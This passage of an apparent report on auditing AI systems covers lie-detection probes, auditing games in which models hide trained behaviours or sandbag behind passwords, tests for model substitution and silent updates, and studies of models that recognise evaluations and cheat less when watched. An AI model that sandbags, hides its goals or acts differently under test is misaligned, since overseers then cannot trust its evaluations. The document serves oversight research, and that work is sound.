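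The chance result applies to a probe that classifies answers one at a time from a model it wasn't trained on. It doesn't contradict the earlier results on canaries, which work because the auditor already knows some of the model's true answers. An auditor who held the weights wouldn't need a probe, since they could run the application through the model themselves and compare the results. The experiment best fits partial access, where the developer runs the model and hands over some internal values with each answer. Goyal and colleagues argue that a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of activations than to flip an answer. That is plausible, but their simulated developer passed on the neighbour's real activations without trying to fake any, and a developer who knew about the probe might alter them.

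In the lie-detection experiment, the four language models said whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes with an instruction to deceive, which the probe couldn't see. An answer counted as a lie if the model got a statement wrong with that instruction but right without it. On average, 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Using 3,000 transcripts and one layer gave 0.98. A developer could therefore provide most of the benefit of white-box access in this task by exposing a single layer.

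These averages combine models with very different results. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, access to deeper layers kept improving the scores, and more transcripts could make up for having no access to layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on Gemma could easily leave Mistral's auditor with too little access.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. In one kind, the model denied knowing an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In a third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. Probes that used every layer and the most transcripts had an average AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On the changed answers, the probes did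 no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

More training data and more access sometimes made probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. After a probe that saw hidden layers had trained on about 560 transcripts, adding more tended to lower its score on unfamiliar lies, even as its score on familiar ones kept rising. For the changed answers, probes that saw hidden layers did worse than probes that saw only a summary of the word probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail led the probes to learn peculiarities of the training lies. This is a serious problem for auditors, who rarely know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

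### What small classifiers and instructed lies can show

Synthetic classifiers are useful because the researchers know each one's true gap and can change one thing at a time. Experiments on them can show what kind of information a task needs, and outputs are enough to measure a gap in a model of any size. But the number of queries needed to replace access probably depends on the model's size, so the lender's auditor can't use results from networks with five inputs and three hidden layers to estimate how many queries would make up for a missing layer in a model with 500 inputs. If the vendor's model consists of decision trees, as many credit models do, it has no hidden layers for the auditor to inspect.

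An auditor also can't measure these trade-offs on the vendor's model, because that would take full access and the correct answers. They would have to rely on measurements from other models, and the differences between Gemma and Mistral suggest that those measurements may not apply to the vendor's model.

Some of the scores may be too high because Goyal and colleagues' trade-off charts show the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test data, a selection an auditor couldn't make in practice. But they point out that a better method might achieve more with the same resources. This matters most for the text-only results on lies. Those probes used little more than the word counts of each exchange, so they couldn't check whether a statement was true. An auditor with an encyclopedia could probably catch most of these lies from the text alone, since they were wrong answers to factual questions. The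 advantage of seeing a hidden layer would then be much smaller than 0.13.

Lies told on instruction may also be unusually easy to detect, because the model's activations may contain traces of the instruction to deceive, and the probe may be detecting those traces instead of the lie. Goyal and colleagues raise this possibility. On Llama, the scores held up best for the false self-descriptions, where the model could also be under instructions to lie. If the lender's vendor told its letter-writing model never to mention postcodes, the instruction might leave a similar trace. A model that had learned in training to leave postcodes out might not show that trace. The experiment also tested only false replies, not omissions like this one.

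### Searching for a planted secret

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model with a secret and another tries to discover the secret. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025, cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell from this comparison which one led to its success. That matters to a vendor, which might be willing to share one but not the other.

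*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so the game could be repeated many times. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to instil the behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models. In each attempt, the agent could chat with a model and use one extra set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

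| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

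The helper was another AI model that wrote a varied set of prompts. The best tools were all black-box, which seems to contradict the result of the 2025 game, but this agent could use the weights only through ready-made tools and had no training data. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which revealed good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might get more out of white-box tools.

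The training method mattered as much as the tool. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. With the best black-box tool, the auditor exposed more than 80 per cent of these, and white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those with the weaker training against confession. Other models had learned from examples of the behaviour itself. On these, white-box tools made almost no difference, and black-box tools helped only modestly, and hardly at all when the model had the stronger training against confession. A developer who wanted to hide something would presumably train the model on examples and use the stronger training against confession.

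The three successful techniques also require more access than an ordinary customer has. The auditor must control the raw text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A chat window normally doesn't allow this, so two auditors with "black-box access" may be able to run very different tests.

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the agent could never raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also tested for false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. For example, the lender might have a language model that can infer applicants' ethnicity from their bank statements but seems unable to when the auditor asks.

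Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into teams. The red team built five models, two of which sandbagged, performing worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were sandbagging.

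The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but couldn't train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also train the models on a few correct answers, and it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

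Queries failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a model that really was weaker. Probes of the activations correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them in honest models. Training worked best, and a single correct example from the relevant test was enough to make both sandbaggers perform at their full ability. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

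Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any. This would suit an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do, but not one trying to establish whether the vendor was dishonest.

The game had only one blue team and a few models, so we can't use it to estimate how often such audits fail. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons. But the red team deliberately trained the models to sandbag, as a dishonest vendor would, and the auditors had far more access than any bank gets from its supplier.

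### Why developers refuse access

Developers worry about trade secrets even when they don't hand over the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have worked out details of a closed model's architecture from the word probabilities it returned. An auditor who works for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Training data may contain personal information, such as the repayment histories of the lender's past borrowers. Cen and Alur point out that the EU's data-protection law limits regulators to access that is necessary and proportionate. California's privacy law also lets businesses leave trade secrets out of their risk assessments, so a vendor may have legal support for refusing access.

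The most serious fear is that someone will steal the weights. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their report, for the British defence think tank RUSI, also describes a former Google employee whom American prosecutors accused of stealing AI trade secrets. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

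The RUSI report rates how much each type of access could help an attacker. Reading a model's internals gets the highest rating for theft, but ordinary queries get a medium one, because a competitor can train an imitation on the answers. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. A vendor that sells its model's answers already takes this risk with every customer, so the risk is a weak reason to refuse to let an auditor query the model.

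The ratings are expert judgements gathered through workshops and consultations, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They describe what an attacker could do with the access, not how often auditors leak or steal anything. Google supported the project and has an interest in its findings.

Giving auditors access also takes up a developer's time. Charnock and colleagues mention that staff must set up safeguards and supervise evaluators, and that this work may delay a release. They suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce the burden.

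### Giving access without giving away the model

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, matched to the EU's Code of Practice, which offer an alternative to giving auditors all or nothing. Even the lowest level provides more than a public chatbot does, including versions of the model without safety training, its unedited reasoning, a way to switch off safety filters and at least 20 business days of access. The middle level adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses, and they consider it a level that developers can clearly provide today. The top level adds full access to activations and complete reports of internal tests.

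These levels only partly match the access that helped in the experiments. An auditor with middle-level access could do the training that brought out the sandbagging models' hidden abilities, but would need top-level access to read the hidden layer that helped most in detecting lies. None of the levels specifically includes control over the raw text, which AuditBench's best tools needed and which should be easy for a developer to provide.

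Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, an auditor with all the training data would still struggle to find a backdoor through queries. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can sometimes make up for less access with more data. Both can be right, because how well this works depends on the task, and neither group measured it for backdoors.

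An auditor can also run white-box tests without holding the weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box access*, the auditor writes the analysis, the developer's servers run it on the model, and the auditor receives only the results. The auditor can try the analysis first on a mock model with mock data. Certain combinations of weights and activations in the results would still let the auditor reconstruct the model, so developers would need a way to object to particular requests and have someone rule on them. If the developer ruled on its own objections, it could block any test it disliked.

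The auditor could instead work on the developer's premises, as outside investigators did at OpenAI in 2026. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Goyal and colleagues caution that placing evaluators inside companies would give a few of them extensive access, while the larger number of auditors outside would be more independent but see much less.

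A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that can run a program while keeping its contents hidden from the machine's owner. The vendor could load its model, the auditor could load test cases, and each would see only the agreed result. The RUSI report recommends enclaves for access to weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time. Speed should be less of a problem for a small credit model.

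Hurel and colleagues also propose that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common terms for levels of access, develop shared security standards, and revise both as they learn from incidents. Their safeguards include staff vetting, passwords that expire automatically, and contracts that require the auditor to destroy data afterwards. Their work covers only outside evaluators of closed frontier models, not government regulators or specialised products like the lender's scoring model.

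Some of these safeguards could weaken the audit. The report recommends logging auditors' sessions and having the developer review patterns in their queries. This may catch a thief, but it also shows the developer which cases the auditor is testing, and a dishonest developer needs that information to alter the model's answers. Giving auditors a separate connection would make it even easier for the developer to treat them differently from customers. A neutral party could keep the log and open it only after a suspected leak, though the developer would then learn of a theft later.

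There is little evidence from practice on how well these arrangements work. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, and the RUSI report of May 2026 contains proposals but no trials. Some developers have offered partial access, such as fine-tuning or word probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters along with details of how they worked. Charnock and colleagues describe this access but not how much it changed the findings. The language-model experiments used models whose weights anyone can download, so they couldn't test whether a secure arrangement gives an auditor enough freedom to find a fault or prevents the auditor from leaking the model.

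## Whether the audited model is the one in use

An audit finding applies only to the version the auditor examined, however much access the auditor had. Upstart replaced its model before its monitor had finished analysing it, though the monitor knew about the change. A vendor could also update a model without telling anyone, or serve a different model under the same name (*model substitution*).

Substitution is most tempting with large language models, because the host pays for the computing power used in every answer. A host can save money by compressing the model (storing its weights with fewer digits) or by passing some requests to a smaller one. The lender's scoring model is cheap to run, so its vendor would save little through substitution, but the vendor changes the model often by retraining it. The language model that writes the refusal letters could change through substitution or retraining.

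### Comparing a service with a reference copy

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer every time. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers from the service with many answers from a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source:

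1. The auditor runs the reference copy, such as the weights that Meta publishes for its Llama models, and collects ten answers to each of 25 prompts.
2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the hosted service, with the same settings, and again collects ten answers to each.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same word or character.
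4. The auditor adds the average match within the reference set to the average match within the service's set, and subtracts twice the average match between the two sets.
5. The auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and repeats the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real result is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the service probably isn't running the reference model as published.

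Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sources match in 8. Adding the same-source averages for both sources and subtracting twice the different-source average gives 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. If both sets of answers came from the same model, the result would be close to zero.

In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test caught the typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It was much weaker against the mildest compression. It caught nearly every model swap overall, but only about three-quarters of swaps between close relatives, such as the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. This weakness matters because serving the small version under the large one's name would save a host money.

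Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that nine companies sold in the summer of 2024, all supposedly running one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights at a stricter 1 per cent significance level, where chance alone would be expected to flag fewer than one service. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one of them differed from the published Llama model about as much as that model differs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

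A failed test doesn't show the cause, which might be compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that changes a model's answers. One was Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and say that no provider learned of the work before publication.

### Partial substitution and resold models

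A host might send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated existing tests against tactics that included this kind of random switching. Switching works well against the test above because the test's result shrinks with the square of the share of answers replaced. If the host replaces 10 per cent of the answers, the 8 in the example falls to 0.08, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to notice, or about 25,000 instead of 250. That is still affordable at these prices, but the host can spot it much more easily.

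Tests can also wrongly flag honest hosts, which add standing instructions of their own or adjust how randomly the model picks words, often without documenting it. Their answers then differ from the reference copy's even though the model is genuine. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes these changes from partial substitution, in which the host uses another model for some of the answers. An honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution leaves most of them unchanged and adds a few that the named model would be very unlikely to write. With 10 per cent replaced, a batch of 50 answers has a 99.5 per cent chance of containing at least one from the substitute. The company reports few false alarms with honest hosts and good detection at low rates of substitution, though it constructed the substituted batches itself.

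The worst results come from resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to closed models in places where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They audited eight models at each of three popular services by fingerprinting, which involves sending specially written questions and matching the replies to those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers.

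Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint that matches another model as strong but not certain evidence of substitution, and they don't infer the seller's intentions from it. A drop in accuracy alone could have other causes. They don't extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test, or treat a pass as evidence about later weeks. The lender is unlikely to buy from such a reseller itself, but its vendor might, and the lender would see only the finished letters.

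### Silent updates

An operator also needs to know whether a service is still running the model it ran last month. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to check. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every candidate a probability, and some services return the probabilities of the top 5 to 20. The researchers send the letter "x", ask for one word or word fragment and record these probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers compare averages over repeated requests.

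They tried the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, alongside two others:

| Method | AUROC for telling altered models from originals | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one word | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Two-sample test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The two-sample test does worse here than in its original paper because many of these alterations were tiny. It became reliable only when the researchers had deleted half of a model's weights, whereas with the probabilities they could detect the deletion of about one weight in 1,000.

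Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services, or about one for every 14 months that a service was monitored. All but three involved models with published weights, where users might expect the most stability. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services.

The changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no record of what the providers had done. They therefore set a very high threshold. An hourly test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise about 88 false alarms a year at each service. Some of the changes may also be harmless. In one, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text they were attached to changed, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it converts words to numbers.

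When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method works only where a service returns probabilities, as 23 per cent of the services reachable through the gateway OpenRouter did. A provider can also obstruct it. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens (words or parts of words) from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes such tests more expensive. A provider that recognised the letter "x" as a test could also store the old probabilities and keep returning them after changing the model.

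Sometimes even the provider doesn't know about a change. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X were served a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Even with these changes, the model's weights may have been exactly those that an auditor had approved.

### When no reference copy exists

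Outsiders can run a reference copy of Llama because Meta publishes the weights, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model. Gao and colleagues suggest using the service's own earlier answers as the reference instead. This shows whether the service has changed, but it can't detect a substitute that the host served from the first day, because the earlier answers would also come from the substitute. Zhang and colleagues used the developers' official services as their reference for closed models, so their audit can't show whether those services ran the models their developers had documented.

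The lender's scoring model is also closed, but it is easier to monitor because it involves no randomness. The same application should get the same score each time, apart from rounding, so the auditor can save the scores from the audit and submit the same applications again later. Retraining would change nearly every score a little, and the auditor would notice immediately. If an update affected only 1 per cent of applicants, 300 repeated applications would include at least one affected applicant about 95 per cent of the time. The auditor would almost certainly miss an edit to a single person's score.

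Like canaries, this check fails if the vendor recognises the old applications. A score may also differ even though the model is the same, if the vendor adds information that has changed since the audit, such as a credit bureau record. The auditor should therefore ask for the complete input along with each score.

Watching the lender's average score cannot replace resubmitting applications, because the average also depends on who applies. If it falls from 0.61 to 0.57, the model may have changed, or the lender may have advertised to a different group of people.

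### Hardware attestation and cryptographic commitments

Special hardware could let outsiders check which model is running without seeing or copying its weights. The vendor would run the model inside a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. When the model loads, the chip computes a hash of the weights and the software and signs it with a key that the chip's maker built in. This signed statement is an *attestation*. The lender checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the auditor recorded. If the hashes match, the enclave has loaded the file that the auditor examined.

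Cai and colleagues see this as a possible way to prove which model a service runs, with trade-offs between security, performance and providers' willingness to adopt it. Buyers must also trust the chip's maker, as Godinot and colleagues point out, and trust that nobody has extracted the key. The attestation covers only what is inside the enclave. Unless the enclave also signs each answer together with the input it received, the vendor could still change the lender's data before they reach the model, alter the score afterwards or send some applications to another machine. Like a signature on the weights, an attestation shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is free of backdoors.

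Publishing a cryptographic commitment to the audited version is simpler and takes almost no computation. The commitment alone doesn't show which model produced a particular answer, so the vendor would have to add a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model did. Gao and colleagues cite a system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. Chauvin and colleagues describe a later system that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights, which is still far too slow for a busy service. They also mention TOPLOC, a technique that needs much less computation. All these methods require the vendor's cooperation.

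The lender might need only a few proofs. Suppose the vendor commits to the model, each answer and the random numbers used to produce it, and the lender later picks 30 answers at random and demands proofs for them. If the vendor had used another model for 10 per cent of its answers, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that it could not prove at least one of the 30. The LIME experiments described earlier suggest that proving every decision may be realistic for a small credit model.

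### When outsiders see a different system

Meta's public Ad Library lets anyone search for adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and Japanese regulators used it to look for scams such as fake celebrity endorsements. In December 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal Meta documents, that the company feared Japan would make it verify advertisers, which would probably have reduced fraud but cost it revenue (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Meta removed more scam adverts, but also tried to make the remaining problem less "discoverable" for the regulators. According to Godinot and colleagues, it worked out which keywords and celebrity names the regulators were using, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found.

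Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), another republication of the report, adds that Meta drew up a "global playbook" to stall such verification rules. Meta disputes that the document shows this. Its spokesman Andy Stone told The Blaze that removing scam adverts from the library is not misleading and that it is "disingenuous" to suggest otherwise.

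Stone has a point, because deleting a scam protects users as well as improving the search results. But the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all adverts, and Meta had specifically cleaned up that sample. The regulators would have needed search terms that Meta could not predict or observe.

In another case at Meta, the system under study changed. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with the company gave some Facebook users a chronological news feed and found that they saw more untrustworthy content than users who kept the normal algorithm. The researchers suggested that social media algorithms might not be the root cause of problems such as polarisation.

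While the experiment was running, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm to push down untrustworthy news, and the published study did not mention them. Courthouse News reports that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later calculated that the changes had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent. This could reverse the result of a comparison between the algorithm and a chronological feed. Suppose the ordinary algorithm shows a user 100 untrustworthy posts, the altered one 76 and a chronological feed 90. The experiment would find that the chronological feed shows more untrustworthy posts than the algorithm, although it shows fewer than the ordinary algorithm.

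Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time. Meta and its research partners also said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. An editor thought the paper needed no correction but worried about people citing it before the next election.

The emergency changes seem to have been a sincere attempt to reduce misinformation, so a company can spoil a study without meaning to deceive anyone. An auditor who tests a system over several weeks should ask for a list of every change made during that time and publish it with the findings.

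### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently in a test even if nobody changes the model or the system around it. The UK's AI Security Institute discusses this kind of problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of its tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, 凤凰网科技 reports. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or acted differently as a result.

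A model can behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use even if the developer didn't plan it. During training, the model attempts huge numbers of artificial, automatically graded tasks and learns whatever behaviour scores well. If these tasks share features, such as invented names or tidy files, the model can learn to behave one way when those features are present and another way when they aren't. An auditor's test cases often have the same features. A language model may therefore learn to recognise an audit without being programmed to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test.

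The evidence on how far this changes behaviour is recent and mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in OpenAI's safety tests with their conduct in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

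Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave it a task that allowed cheating, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, changed little, from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also fit with OpenAI's, because the added line mentions behaviour and so partly reveals the test's purpose.

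In 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in the model's internals that linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is in use.

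The lender's scoring model can't do any of this deliberately, because it applies the same formula to every file. A language model that reads bank statements might do so, especially if the auditor invents the applicants. The auditor could instead copy real statements, change one detail in each and send them through the lender's ordinary website. The lender can also compare the results with live decisions. If the model rejected 30 per cent of 1,000 real applicants and 22 per cent of 1,000 test applicants with similar finances, the 8-point difference would be about twice the margin of error. The auditor would have good reason to doubt that the test reflected normal use.

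### What an operator can do

The lender's contract can name a fixed version and forbid the vendor from replacing it without the lender's consent. Many providers of language models already sell fixed versions, but customers have no practical way to confirm that they are getting the version they chose. A fixed credit model also becomes less accurate as borrowers and the economy change. A reasonable compromise is to score the same applications with the old and new versions for a few weeks, so that the lender can compare approval rates, accuracy and the gap between groups before it agrees to switch.

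The contract should also require notice of changes and specify which changes count. These should include new weights, compression, a change of supplier, and changes to the cut-off, the data preparation, the reference group used for the explanations, or any standing instructions to a language model.

The lender can gather some evidence of its own by repeating reference tests. It could save the scores of 300 applications on the day of the audit and resubmit them every month, mixed in with ordinary traffic. For the letter-writing model it would need a two-sample test, which will sometimes raise a false alarm. If each monthly test has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an honest vendor has an 11 per cent chance of being flagged at least once a year. The lender should repeat a failed test with fresh answers before accusing the vendor, because two false alarms in a row would happen only about once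 in 10,000 tries. If the vendor rents the language model from someone else, only the vendor may be able to see the word probabilities, so the lender could ask it to run the cheaper hourly check and share the results.

Finally, the lender should keep its own record of each application as the model received it, with the score, the reason, the time and the model version. It should keep these records for at least the life of the loan and any period in which the borrower could sue. The lender can't verify the version number the vendor reports, but it can require the vendor to sign that number with every score. A vendor that secretly swapped models would then have to sign thousands of false statements, and the lender would have copies of them.

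## What operators check in practice

Many of these checks would require few resources, and some need only the operator's own records. The best evidence of how many operators carry them out comes from American hospitals, because a national survey collects this information. Hospitals use predictive models to flag patients who may deteriorate, return after discharge or miss an appointment, and most get at least some of these models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Unlike the lender in the running example, which sees repayments only from people it lent to, a hospital usually learns what happened to its patients whether or not the model flagged them.

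### How far testing increased between 2023 and 2024

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology every year, and two analyses of its data seem to show a large rise in testing between 2023 and 2024. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues used answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. They found that 65 per cent used AI or predictive models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* (2025). Of those users, 79 per cent had models from their records vendor, 61 per cent had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), by the federal health-technology office, ONC, reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive models in 2024, and that 82 per cent of those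 users tested for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias.

Most of the apparent leap comes from a change of definition. In both years the survey asked what share of its models a hospital had evaluated on local data, and offered the answers all, most, some, few, none and don't know. ONC's 82 and 74 per cent include hospitals that had tested only a few models. Nong's figures closely match the share that had tested all or most of them. ONC reports both counts for both years:

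| Share of hospitals using predictive models that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The share of hospitals that tested any models barely changed, but hospitals that already tested some began testing more of them, especially for bias. Survey wording explains little of this increase, since the question about testing stayed the same.

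The results also depend on which hospitals are included. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models were not built into their records system. In this larger group, 66 per cent had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 53 per cent for bias. A third did none of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation) for most of their models.

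The newest survey, reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), gives no figures on testing, so it doesn't show whether testing has improved since. It found that 69 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and that 74 per cent of those got some of it from their records vendor. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into their records system roughly doubled in a year, from 32 to 61 per cent. Hospitals have less experience of testing generative AI, and Everson and colleagues note that the methods for testing it are still emerging.

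### Which hospitals test least

Independent hospitals test their predictive models least. In ONC's 2024 figures, 41 per cent of independent hospitals using such models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and 31 per cent had done so for bias. Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, the figures were 76 and 62 per cent. The gap in accuracy testing grew between 2023 and 2024, as the rate rose by 10 percentage points among system members and fell by 3 among independents.

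Government-owned hospitals and critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, also test less than average. Customers of the smaller records vendors do too: 52 per cent had tested most models for accuracy, compared with 80 per cent of the market leader's customers. Nong's team found that hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test, probably because both jobs need the same skills. The hospitals that rely most on a vendor therefore tend to check its work least, much like the small banks for which validation guidance is weakest.

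The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the reasons Nong's team suggested, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires testing. Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure accuracy precisely, which more money wouldn't fix. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 40 develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the model catches 24 of them, its measured detection rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. If eight of the 40 patients are Black, the margin for that group is about 34 points, so a year of data could hide a very large difference between groups. Small hospitals would need to pool their results with similar hospitals or test over several years, by which time the vendor may have updated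 the model.

### What a hospital means by "evaluated"

The survey goes to each hospital's chief executive, who passes it to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology. It gives sensitivity (the share of real cases that a model catches) as an example of accuracy, and equal false-alarm rates across races as an example of bias. It has no questions about who did the evaluation, how many patients it covered, or when it was done. A hospital could truthfully answer yes if the vendor's staff ran a single check on the hospital's data before installation.

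The survey also doesn't cover the results of evaluations, so a hospital that tested a model, found it poor and kept using it would count as having evaluated it.

In 2024, 15 per cent of respondents answered "don't know" when asked about their hospital's testing for accuracy, and 21 per cent did so for bias. Most others reported some testing, which leaves only about 3 per cent that said they had tested nothing for accuracy and 5 per cent for bias. Some of those who answered "don't know" probably work at hospitals that never tested. Others may not have known about testing done elsewhere in their hospital, since three-quarters of hospitals said that several people or committees were accountable for evaluation.

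For-profit hospitals reported the highest testing rates, at 83 per cent for both accuracy and bias. Most groups reported noticeably less testing for bias than for accuracy. Perhaps the chains that own the for-profit hospitals test for both centrally, or one head office filled in the same answers for many hospitals. About half of all hospitals responded to the survey. ONC weighted the answers to represent the rest, but weighting by size or ownership can't correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little testing to report.

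### What one hospital found when it tested the Epic sepsis model

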